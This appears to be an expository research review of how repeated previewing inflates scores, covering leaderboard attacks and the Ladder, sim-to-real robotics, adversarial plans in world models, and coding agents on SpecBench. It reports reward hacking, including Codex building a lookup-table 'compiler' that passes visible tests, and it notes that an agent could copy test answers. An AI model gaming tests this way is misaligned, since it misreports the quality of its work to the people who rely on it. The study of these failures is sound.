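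In the email preview, each version of the rules would mark emails as urgent at random, depending on their text. On new emails, each version and any vote among them would be right half the time. On the 500 test emails, the best of 100 random versions scores about 56% on average, while a vote among the versions that scored at least 50% scores about 60%. With 500 versions, these scores rise to about 57% and 71%. Trying more random versions and keeping the best soon adds little to the score, while using the feedback to choose which versions vote continues to raise it, even though the agent has learned nothing about which emails are urgent.

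Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. That score became more inflated as submissions accumulated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed near 50%.

An agent can produce a similar effect without intending an attack, because keeping and combining the parts of earlier drafts that scored well is an ordinary way to revise. Similarly, Woodruff and Zhou (2026) point out in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* that when an algorithm's outputs influence its later inputs, a series of harmless-looking interactions can gradually destroy a statistical guarantee.

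### Replies that reveal less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, limits what a participant can learn from each score. If a new submission beats the best so far by a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score. Since scores run from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.01 allows only about 100 improvements, however many submissions arrive. The possible feedback histories differ only in when the improvements happened and what the new scores were, so there are few enough for a union bound to remain useful. The worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard the attack produces an error that grows with the square root of *k*.

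Bertran and colleagues tested a stricter version, which returns one bit indicating whether the submission beat the previous best. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, about 14 million histories can lead to the seventh improvement, compared with about 10¹⁵ for 50 unrestricted bits. With 5,000 test cases, the bound on the gap at that point is 4.7 percentage points.

Parallel sessions weaken this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases sufficient for the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. By the same reasoning, ten agent sessions that pool their results might need about ten times as many cases as one.

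Another remedy is to add random noise to the score. Dwork and colleagues took this idea from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database without exposing any individual in it. With enough noise, a single test case has little influence on the score, so the agent's next plan cannot depend much on that case. A simple algorithm of this kind can answer about *n*² adaptive questions from *n* samples, while exact averages can fail after about *n*. Noise can therefore make a preview more reliable over many revisions, even though it makes each score less exact.

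### Simulators that always give the same answer

Many simulators and test suites add no noise, so the same plan gets the same score every time. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, proved that for every deterministic method of answering queries, however it rounds the scores, some analyst can force a substantial error after about *n*·log *n* adaptive queries. Efficient randomized methods can accurately answer about *n*².

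The analyst in the proof starts with a list of every sample the preview might hold. Because the method is deterministic, the analyst can work out the answer it would give to a question for each possible sample. The analyst then picks a question for which any acceptable answer rules out at least a tenth of the remaining samples. Repeating this eventually identifies the actual sample, and the analyst can then ask a question for which that sample gives a badly wrong answer.

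No real agent could do this at scale, because the analyst needs unlimited computing power and must already know the true distribution of cases. An agent that knew the distribution would have little reason to run a preview. The proof also allows the analyst about 44,000 queries for 500 cases, while the network configuration agent GraphCue stops after 20 attempts. Cohen and colleagues show that, against analysts with realistic computing power, a deterministic method can also support about *n*² queries if it adds noise from a pseudorandom generator. The generator stretches a few random bits taken from the sample into many that look random.

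The simple voting attack is the more practical concern for a simulator that returns exact scores on the same 500 recorded situations, because the attack needs almost no computation. Rerunning the simulator on those situations would not reveal the inflated scores. To limit the inflation, developers can add noise, return less detail or use fresh situations. The limit that Cohen and colleagues proved applies only to methods that must answer every query accurately. The Ladder is also a fixed rule, but it can stay reliable for far more queries because it only has to be accurate about the best score so far.

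The *n*² limit applies to efficient methods that must work for any distribution of cases. Huh (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, shows that the sample size an efficient method needs can grow with only the logarithm of the number of questions if no case is more than a fixed number of times as likely in reality as under a known process. This could help when engineers know how situations arise but not how a plan will perform in them.

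### Why reused benchmarks have held up

Machine learning researchers have tuned their models against the same public test sets for years, so under the worst-case theory their scores could be badly inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for two heavily used collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell significantly on the new images, but the models' ranking hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on an old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old images, later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the new images were harder.

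The finding is less reassuring for an agent with a fixed pass mark, because a preview can rank plans correctly and still overstate how often each will succeed. A plan that just reaches the pass mark in the preview may fall below it in reality.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Participants could check their progress repeatedly against one hidden test set, while a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing scores on the two sets showed little evidence of substantial overfitting. This suggests that severe cases were uncommon, although Dwork and colleagues had earlier cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of the problem.

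One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder, even when they can see exact scores. Another, from Bertran and colleagues, is that successful methods are usually combinations of familiar choices that can be described very briefly. If an agent would always end with one of a few thousand sensible plans, its preview gap will be much smaller than one would estimate by counting all possible replies.

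They tested this explanation on agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus model, using eight machine learning tasks that ranged from classifying images to modelling language. The agents made up to several hundred attempts and saw a score after each one. On all eight tasks, these scores stayed close to the agents' results on a held-out check. Agents that learned only whether they had beaten their previous best did as well or slightly better. Another model then summarised the successful methods in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and fresh agents without access to the test cases tried to reproduce them. In 38 of 41 cases, they came within 5% of the original result or exceeded it, so little of what made the methods successful could have been specific to the test cases.

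### Do agents that read error reports behave the same way?

That experiment shows that a strong model doesn't automatically exploit a score it can query hundreds of times. But each score summarised thousands of cases, and the agents had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and choose between them by the metric. Many preview loops have only a few dozen test cases and return the exact input that failed, the expected result and the line of code responsible. An agent can use those details to make the failed case pass without fixing the underlying fault.

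Bertran and colleagues also created conditions that favoured overfitting by giving agents the test cases and telling them to maximise the score above all else. For several tasks, they used smaller test sets or deliberately wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better than the held-out result, often because the agent had trained its model on the test cases. New agents that worked from short descriptions could not reproduce these gains. Because access, instructions and sometimes the data changed together, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of detailed feedback.

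In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) isolated one form of detail, separate scores for separate tasks. The Ladder works because only a few submissions can set a new overall record. With many criteria, far more submissions can set a record on at least one, and each of them releases information. They prove that, in the worst case, the Ladder loses its advantage when the number of criteria is proportional to the logarithm of the number of submissions.

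They then ran a version of the voting attack on four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Each submission was a "router", which sent every question to one of two language models according to a random rule. The attacker submitted 2,048 routers on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, then built a final router by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw the task scores of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. The final router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials with overall scores and 95.2% of trials with task scores. It never came first on the held-out questions.

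This was a deliberate attack that used far more submissions than most preview loops allow, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development encounters the problem. Still, the result weakens the comparison with human analysts who watched a single score, because a preview can give more detailed feedback. GraphCue's verifier, for example, reports separately on several kinds of fault. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit, while an agent may run its preview thousands of times.

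The evidence supports some confidence in a score that summarises thousands of random cases, even after hundreds of revisions, but much less in a pass on a few dozen cases whose failures the agent has read one by one. The agent has used those cases to revise its plan, so its success on them is weak evidence of how it will do on others.

### Omissions and access to the code

All these bounds relate a score on a random sample to performance in the population the sample came from. They don't cover differences between that population and reality. A random sample of the shop's staging records can show how well a script works on staging, but the script could still fail on all 20,000 live records (4% of the database) that staging lacks.

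If a physics simulator has the wrong friction, there may be no random sample, and the union bound does not limit the harm this error can cause. Feedback can increase the harm by steering the agent towards plans that work only with the simulated friction.

The theory also assumes that the agent learns about the preview only from its replies. Woodruff and Zhou distinguish a *black-box* adversary, who sees only an algorithm's outputs, from a *white-box* adversary, who can also see its internal state and random choices. One of their example algorithms estimates the sum of the squares of a list of numbers by multiplying each number by a secret random sign, adding up the results and squaring the total. If the list has 1,000 entries, each either 1 or -1, the correct answer is 1,000. A white-box adversary can read the signs and choose a list that matches them exactly, which makes the algorithm return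 1,000,000.

A coding agent that can read the simulator's source code or the test files is in a similar position. In the email example, it could copy the 500 test emails and their answers into its rules, score 100%, and mark every new email at random. The agent would need only one attempt, so capping revisions or limiting feedback to pass/fail would not prevent this.

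## Experiments with physics simulators and learned world models

Robotics researchers ran into these problems decades ago, because a controller that succeeds in a simulator eventually has to run a real machine. Unlike some coding agents, these controllers could not read the simulator's code, but they still came to depend on its faults because the search kept whatever scored well.

### Evolved controllers and simulated noise

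In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey used artificial evolution to design controllers for the Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. The controllers were small neural networks that turned sensor readings into wheel speeds. A program scored each network in a simulator, then bred new networks from the better scorers and changed them at random. Some runs rewarded driving fast and straight among obstacles, and others rewarded approaching a lamp.

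Real sensors and motors are noisy, so the researchers repeated the search with three levels of simulated noise: none, the level they had measured on the robot, and twice that level. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the robot and scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. With the measured noise, the match averaged about 8 for both avoiding obstacles and approaching the lamp. The averages for the two tasks were 6.2 and 5.6 without noise, and 6.8 and 5.4 with double noise.

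One network that evolved without noise circled the simulated arena by turning exactly ninety degrees every time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off this circuit and hit objects on the side where the network ignored its sensors. Another network evolved with double noise. When the robot faced the lamp, the readings from its two light sensors were just too weak to make this network drive forward, but random noise in the simulator often pushed them over the limit. This rarely happened on the real robot, which had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

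The scores are weak evidence, since the researchers assigned them by eye and ran only five searches per condition. But the two failures show that noise alone is no protection. If a simulator adds the same kind of noise on every trial, a controller can come to rely on that noise as it would on any other feature of the simulator.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, developed a remedy from this observation. He divided a simulator into two parts. The *base set* contains the interactions that the designer models because the task needs them, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The *implementation aspects* are everything else the program has to fill in, whether or not it resembles reality. A controller should depend only on the base set, so Jakobi randomly varied the implementation aspects between trials and averaged each controller's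 score over ten trials. A controller that relied on an arbitrary detail would then do badly on some trials. He also varied the base set slightly, to favour controllers that could tolerate errors in it.

Jakobi tested the method on a T-shaped maze. A light shone on the robot from one side of the first corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards that side. Instead of modelling the junction, the simulator moved the robot from the end of the first corridor to the middle of a second one, facing its wall. The simulated robot therefore had a solid wall behind it where the real one would have an opening, and he randomised the sensor readings from that stretch of wall. The whole simulator took about 300 lines of code. A typical evolved network completed the task in all 60 trials on the real robot, in corridors of three widths. Sixty successes in a row are compatible with a failure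 rate of up to about 5%.

A pass in a crude simulator can thus be trustworthy if the controller has to succeed in many versions of the simulator that differ wherever it is wrong. This requires knowing where it is wrong, and Jakobi warned that implementation aspects can be subtle and hard to spot. He also warned that no reliable controller evolves with too much variation. In the online shop example, varying the staging data would have exposed the ten-digit script only if someone had thought to vary the length of the phone entries.

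### An agent that cheated its own model of a game

A learned world model has faults that no engineer put there. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks to predict what would happen next in a version of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They trained a small controller entirely inside these predictions, then moved it to the actual game.

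In some runs, the controller found a way of moving that made fireballs disappear after the monsters had fired them, which no move can do in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a controller can easily find a policy that looks good only because it leads to situations far from the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes this as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

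The model drew each prediction from a range of possible outcomes, and a setting called temperature controlled how random the draw was. In the conference version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber report that at a temperature of 0.1 the model was almost deterministic, and the monsters in it never fired, whatever the agent did. Controllers trained in this model usually got the perfect score of 2,100 there, but then did worse in the real game than a player acting at random.

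The controller had to find the exploit that made fireballs disappear. The monsters that never fired, by contrast, were an omission in the preview itself. With no fireballs to dodge, a perfect score didn't show whether the controller could dodge them, and more attempts would not have changed that. Raising the temperature made the model harder to exploit but eventually less realistic, so the designers had to choose a temperature that balanced the two.

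### Simulation optimization bias

These cases show that exploitation happens, but not how far to discount a simulated score. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) proposed a way to estimate this for robots. Engineers rarely know a machine's exact masses, friction and delays, so the paper describes these quantities with a probability distribution. Each random draw from it defines one version of the simulator.

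Let *J*(*θ*) be the average score of a controller *θ* over all possible versions, and *Ĵ*ₙ(*θ*) its average over *n* versions drawn at random. Training finds the controller with the highest *Ĵ*ₙ. The *simulation optimization bias* is the amount by which this highest score exceeds, on average, the best score that any controller truly achieves:

bias = E[max *Ĵ*ₙ(*θ*)] − max *J*(*θ*)

Each maximum is taken over all controllers. As with the optimizer's curse, Jensen's inequality implies that the bias is never negative. In any sample of simulators, the top score is at least as high as the truly best controller's score, which on average equals that controller's true value.

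Suppose, for example, that friction is either low or high, with equal probability. Controller A scores 10 with low friction and 0 with high friction, B does the reverse, and C scores 6 with either. C has the highest average, 6. But in a single random simulator, either A or B scores 10, so the bias is 4. Two random simulators have the same friction half the time, and the top score is again 10. Otherwise C comes first with 6. The average top score is now 8, so the bias falls to 2. Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias never increases as the number of simulators, *n*, grows.

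The bias is only part of the disappointment. The controller picked in a single simulator scores 10 there and 5 on average elsewhere, which makes a preview gap of 5. Four points of this are the bias, and the last point arises because training picked A or B when C was better. The shortfall of a chosen controller *θ*ᶜ from the best one is its *optimality gap*:

*G*(*θ*ᶜ) = max *J*(*θ*) − *J*(*θ*ᶜ)

Nobody can compute this exactly, because it would take infinitely many simulators. It can be estimated by drawing *n* fresh simulators, training another controller specially for them, and measuring by how much it beats the chosen one there:

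*Ĝ*ₙ(*θ*ᶜ) = max *Ĵ*ₙ(*θ*) − *Ĵ*ₙ(*θ*ᶜ)

On average, this estimate equals the true optimality gap plus the bias. Controller A, for example, has a true gap of 1. In one fresh simulator, the best controller for that simulator beats A by 0 if friction is low and by 10 if it is high. The average is 5, which is the gap of 1 plus the bias of 4. Since neither the gap nor the bias can be negative, a small average estimate means both are small.

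Muratore and colleagues built this estimate into a stopping rule. Their algorithm, SPOTA, trains a candidate controller on one set of random simulators. It then makes several copies of the candidate, called references, and trains each one further on its own new set. SPOTA runs the candidate and each reference in that reference's simulators, with identical starting positions and noise, and records the differences in score. Training does not always find the best controller, so a reference sometimes loses to the candidate. SPOTA then looks for another reference that does better, and counts the difference as zero if it finds none. It uses all the differences to calculate an upper confidence limit on the average gap. Training ends if the limit is below a preset threshold; otherwise, SPOTA starts again with more simulators.

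SPOTA stops when further training on other versions of the preview would improve the controller only slightly, whereas an ordinary preview loop stops when a plan does well in the preview. This takes more computing time, because the algorithm has to solve the task again for every reference solution.

The researchers tested the controllers on two real machines, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Controllers trained in a single simulator, with the manufacturer's values for every quantity, solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all ten with the pole. Controllers trained on randomised simulators succeeded in most cases.

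Those controllers included ones from EPOpt, an earlier method that randomises the simulator but lacks SPOTA's stopping rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence for varying the simulator and weaker evidence for the stopping rule. The estimate also relies on reality matching one of the simulator's possible versions. All the controllers did worse with the pole than their simulated results suggested, and Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was heavy wear on a plastic gear, which their simulator did not model. If every version of a simulator omits the wear, comparing controllers across versions cannot reveal its effect.

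Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, studied the case in which no setting of the simulator matches reality. They had a robot arm push a puck. A controller trained in simulation failed all six trials on the real arm. The researchers then used the simulator for a less exacting task, learning a variety of ways to make contact with the puck. The real arm tried these out, and a controller trained on the resulting data succeeded in all six trials. The simulator was accurate enough for finding useful experiments, but not for approving a final plan. This approach requires a task in which failed attempts are acceptable.

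### What happens to a plan when the planner keeps searching

The robot experiments compared how finished controllers performed in simulation and in reality. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) instead executed the plan after every round of revision, which shows when more previewing starts to do harm.

The experiments used DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, three world models that other researchers had released. Each model converts a camera image into a list of numbers, called the *latent state*, and predicts how that state will change after a block of five actions. The planner receives a picture of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted final state is as close as possible to the goal's latent state. The distance between those two states is the *predicted cost*. In the Wall and TwoRoom tasks, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, and in the Cube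 task, a robot arm has to move a cube.

The main planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM). It starts by drawing 300 sequences of 25 actions each from a probability distribution. The world model predicts where each sequence leads. CEM keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and fits a new distribution to them, so that the next 300 sequences resemble the ones it kept. After 30 rounds, it returns the mean of the last distribution as its plan. Its only feedback comes from the world model's previews of these 9,000 sequences.

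On the 148 Wall problems with DINO-WM, the plan's success rate rose to 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and, in a longer run, to 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout. In one problem, the plan after ten iterations took the agent through the door to the goal, while the plan after 30 left it on the wrong side of the wall, although the model predicted that it would reach the goal. The other two tasks, which Tian and colleagues ran with LeWM, showed the same pattern in a milder form, with success falling from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom.

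To find the cause, the researchers executed 50 candidate sequences from a single iteration on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, the true difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the predicted difference. At iteration 20, it was only 44%. The early iterations had removed the clearly bad sequences, and the predicted costs of the rest differed mainly because of model error. Choosing the sequence with the lowest predicted cost then mostly meant choosing the one whose cost the model underestimated most, consistent with the optimizer's curse.

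### How often the search loses a good plan

Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the world model predicts that it will reach the goal, but it fails to when executed. Such a plan is a false pass. The term "adversarial" comes from image recognition, where researchers can adjust a picture until a classifier is almost certain it shows a cat, although a person sees only coloured blocks.

They evaluate a planner by its *adversarial rate*. They run the planner once on each problem and execute the plan it has after each iteration. Among the problems that at least one of these plans solves, the adversarial rate is the share that the final plan fails. They measured it for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The second planner, MPPI, also samples action sequences and gives more weight to those with a low predicted cost.

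| Task and planner | World model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost by the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 solved |
| Wall, CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 solved |
| Reacher, CEM | LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 solved |
| Wall, MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 solved |
| Cube, MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 solved |
| Cube, CEM | LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 solved |
| Wall, CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 solved |
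| PushT, CEM | LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 solved |
| TwoRoom, CEM | LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 solved |
| TwoRoom, MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 solved |
| PushT, CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 solved |
| PushT, CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 solved |
| PointMaze, CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 solved |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. These seven include all three world models and both planners, so the losses do not come from a single faulty model or planner. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of them lost nothing. Long searches against a learned model are sometimes harmless, but the only way to find out whether they are is to execute some of the plans.

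The adversarial rate counts only the problems that the search solved at some point but whose final plan fails. With CEM and DINO-WM on Wall, 90 of the 148 final plans failed. The search had earlier solved 64 of these problems and had never solved the other 26. The rate also includes problems whose plans switched back and forth between success and failure and happened to end on a failure. On Cube, CEM lost 25 problems by this measure, but its final plans solved only about nine fewer than the plans from its best iteration. This switching may account for nearly all of a rate of a few percent, but the fall on Wall is far too large to explain this way.

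### Why the model cannot spot its own bad plans

If an agent could use its world model to recognise adversarial plans, it could reject them or ask a person about them. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores on problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration, where each later plan either still worked or had become adversarial. They report how well each score separates the two groups as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial plan scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

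The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. A standard test for unfamiliar data, the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example, scored 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other novelty tests scored 0.56 and 0.63. All of these scores are based on the predicted future, which 30 iterations of search have made look like an arrival at the goal. On Wall, the predicted final states of all but one of the adversarial plans were as close to the training data as a real image would be.

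An agent therefore can't rely on its world model's uncertainty alone to decide when to ask for help. The model made equally confident and realistic predictions for the plans that failed, so an agent that consulted a person only when the model was unsure would have gone ahead with most of these plans.

The planned actions are slightly more useful for detecting adversarial plans. On Wall, some adversarial plans contain actions larger than any in the training data, and scores based on this reached 0.61 and 0.63. When the researchers clipped every action to the range of the training data, the adversarial rate on Wall fell from 52% to 37%, and success rose from 39% to 52%. On Cube, where only 3% of actions were out of range before clipping, the adversarial rate stayed at 16% and success fell slightly. The harmful plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts.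 Clipping also lowered success on TwoRoom, from 77% to 70%.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues propose a remedy they call the *round-trip check*, which compares the planned actions with the predicted future. The world model predicts states from actions, and a second, small network estimates which actions led from each state to the next. If its estimate differs from the plan, the predicted future is not what those actions normally produce, and the plan receives a penalty.

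Suppose a plan tells the agent to move a total of ten units to the right in one block, but the world model predicts a state only five units away. The second network, trained on recorded movements, estimates that such a change takes about five units of action. The mismatch of five units counts against the plan, no matter how close the predicted state is to the goal.

The network estimates only the sum of the five actions in a block. Five small steps to the right and one large step followed by four pauses end in the same place, so the network cannot tell from the states before and after the block which happened. On TwoRoom, the network predicted the sums almost perfectly, while a version that tried to predict the individual actions did no better than guessing their average. An earlier method, ACID, compares individual actions, so with these world models, part of its penalty on good plans comes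 from details that no network could recover.

In each iteration, the planner ranks its candidates by an adjusted cost:

adjusted cost = *ĉ* + *β* · [*σ*(*ĉ*) / *σ*(*r*)] · *r*

Here *ĉ* is the predicted cost and *r* is the average squared mismatch over the blocks of the plan. Each *σ* is the standard deviation of one of these quantities among the current candidates, and dividing by it puts both on the same scale. The weight *β* is the only setting to choose. The check can work without identifying adversarial plans with certainty, as long as it penalises them more than good plans by enough to offset their falsely low predicted costs.

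With the check, success on Wall after 30 iterations rose from 39% to 76%, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. The extra planning time was between 0.2% and 3.1%. The other remedies that the researchers tried with CEM did less:

| Method | Success on Wall | Success on Cube |
|---|---|---|
| CEM alone | 39% | 64% |
| Clipping the actions | 52% | 61% |
| Stopping at the best iteration | 56% | 68% |
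| Penalising disagreement among five world models | 61% | not reported |
| Checking single actions, as in ACID | 64% | 71% |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% |

Success rose for all seven combinations with a high adversarial rate, though in two of them the gain was too small to rule out chance. The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 56% to 94%. On Reacher, success rose only from 37% to 41%. Reacher's actions are forces on the joints of an arm, and their effects do not simply add up within a block.

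The check can also lower the success rate. With JEPA-WM, success fell from 67% to 52% on PushT, where CEM alone had lost only 6% of its solved problems, and from 100% to 92% on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring a planner's adversarial rate on about 50 problems and omitting the check if the rate is low.

One result suggests that the check becomes less reliable when CEM searches for longer. On Wall, success with the check was 76% after 30 iterations but 65% after 60. The check is part of the objective that CEM minimises, so a longer search may find plans that satisfy both the model and the check but still fail. On Cube, however, success was slightly higher after 60 iterations.

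### How far the result carries

Tian and colleagues execute their plans in the benchmark's simulator. This made it practical to execute the plan after every iteration on hundreds of problems, but the simulator has no worn gears or slipping wheels. The experiment measures how far a learned model departs from the simulator. On a real robot, the simulator's own errors would add to that gap.

Much of the damage on Wall also comes from faulty position labels in the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the training images, but only one in the accompanying labels. DINO-WM learned both rates and so underestimated how far an action changes the position, and the adversarial plans exploited this error with actions that were too large. After the researchers briefly retrained the model on corrected labels, CEM's adversarial rate fell to 5% and its success rose to 82%, without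 any check. Four of the seven high rates in the table come from Wall, so the table may overstate how common the problem is with clean data, though the other three come from Cube and Reacher.

The usual quality control missed the labelling error because DINO-WM's error on held-out data, the standard measure of a model's accuracy, looked normal. On TwoRoom, recalibrating part of LeWM cut its held-out error from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, call the underlying problem *objective mismatch*, meaning that developers fit a simulator to predict accurately, while an agent needs the plans optimised in it to work well. A search can concentrate on the few situations where a model that is accurate on average is badly wrong.

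Replanning limits the harm in many applications. Robots usually carry out a plan, check where they ended up, and plan again from there. Under the standard procedure for Wall, CEM stops after ten iterations, before its plans get worse. After a second plan, its success reached 88%, almost the same as the 89% with the round-trip check. Benchmark results normally include replanning, which helps explain why other researchers had described CEM as fairly robust to model errors. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81% with replanning.

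An agent whose first action is irreversible cannot try a second plan, so the relevant figure on Wall is the success rate of the first plan alone. This was 54% for CEM and 66% with the check, even though the search stopped after ten iterations. Such an agent also cannot find the best number of iterations by executing one plan after another, so someone has to choose it beforehand on similar problems where failure is harmless. When Tian and colleagues did this with a separate set of problems, CEM's success on Wall rose from 39% to 56%, which equaled its success at the best iteration on the test problems.

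## Experiments with coding agents and visible tests

A coding agent usually receives a suite of tests along with its task. It can run the tests repeatedly, read the failures and change its program until every test passes. The tests therefore serve as a preview of how the program will work when people use it. Unlike the robot controllers and planners, a coding agent can often read the expected answers in the test files and even edit the files.

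Stroebl and colleagues measured false passes among short programs written by models that retried without feedback. In newer experiments, agents revise their programs in response to failed tests, and some programs are thousands of lines long, too long for a person to check closely.

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted. They have measured it in three ways. The first is to run held-out tests, which show whether a program that passes the visible tests also works on other cases, but a program can fail them because of either an exploit or an honest mistake. The second is to write visible tests that contradict the task's instructions. A program that follows the instructions can't pass these tests, so every pass must come from an exploit, but such tasks are unusual in practice. The third is to have a separate evaluator, such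 as a person, a fixed set of rules or another language model, examine the program or the agent's actions. An evaluator can catch an exploit that passes every held-out test, but it can also misjudge legitimate code.

### Hidden tests that combine features

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to the core of an operating system. The reference solutions have between about 1,500 and 110,000 lines of code. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the specification requires to work together. For a database, separate visible tests cover selecting records, joining two tables and grouping results, and a hidden test may combine all three in one query. Each task's reference solution passes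 both sets, so every task is solvable.

Zhao and colleagues measured the preview gap in about 2,000 runs with three agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source OpenCode, which they ran with several models. The gap here is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. In each run, one of three separate search programs decided which draft the agent should work on next. AIDE explores several branches and expands the draft with the highest visible score. Linear and Autoresearch refine a single line of drafts, and Autoresearch also keeps the best draft so far.

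The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had an average gap of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points with each of the three search programs. Gaps were larger on bigger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. However, code size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21).

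The clearest exploit appeared on the task of writing a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its own "compiler" returned these stored results without translating any code. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but AIDE chose the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

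### Exploits and lack of skill

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking. But a test that combines three features is harder than three tests of one feature each, so a programmer who isn't trying to game the tests may pass the single-feature tests and fail the combined one.

Much of Zhao and colleagues' evidence fits this simpler explanation. They inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical failure was a database with a separate routine for each feature and no shared record of which columns existed. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the grouping routine could not find columns that the joining routine had added. They describe this as a natural result of working through the tests one feature at a time. Less capable models also had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, as one would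 expect if the hidden tests measure skill.

They then made combined tests visible, which should close the gap if agents can combine features but have no incentive to. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which is just one of that task's 11 hidden tests. But the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that extra tests help when an agent is capable of the work but lacks feedback, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

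The gap is therefore a good measure of how much a visible score overstates a program's quality, but it doesn't reliably show how often agents cheat. If a database passes the visible tests but fails on ordinary queries, the pass is false whether the agent cheated or lacked the skill to build it. The remedy depends on the cause, since a rule against exploits won't help an agent that can't design a compiler. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing these programs with ones the same agents wrote from the specification alone.

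An incomplete test suite can also produce a gap between visible and hidden test scores without any exploit. In an earlier project, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler, working against an established suite of more than 900 test programs until the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench, this compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The earlier suite had checked only valid programs, an omission similar to the shop's missing 20,000 records.

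All four SpecBench researchers work at Weco AI, which builds search agents of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in how people evaluate such agents. Three of them also helped write the paper that introduced AIDE. Still, the results do not consistently favour AIDE. It led to the best hidden scores with Codex but the largest gap with OpenCode, and it selected the lookup table.

### Whether more revision helps

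Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at every step and found that it did not disappear. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew in the later steps, and the largest gaps often grew too. For Autoresearch, the typical gap stayed flatter but remained above zero. If the agents were gradually turning crude drafts into sound programs, a longer search should have shrunk the gap.

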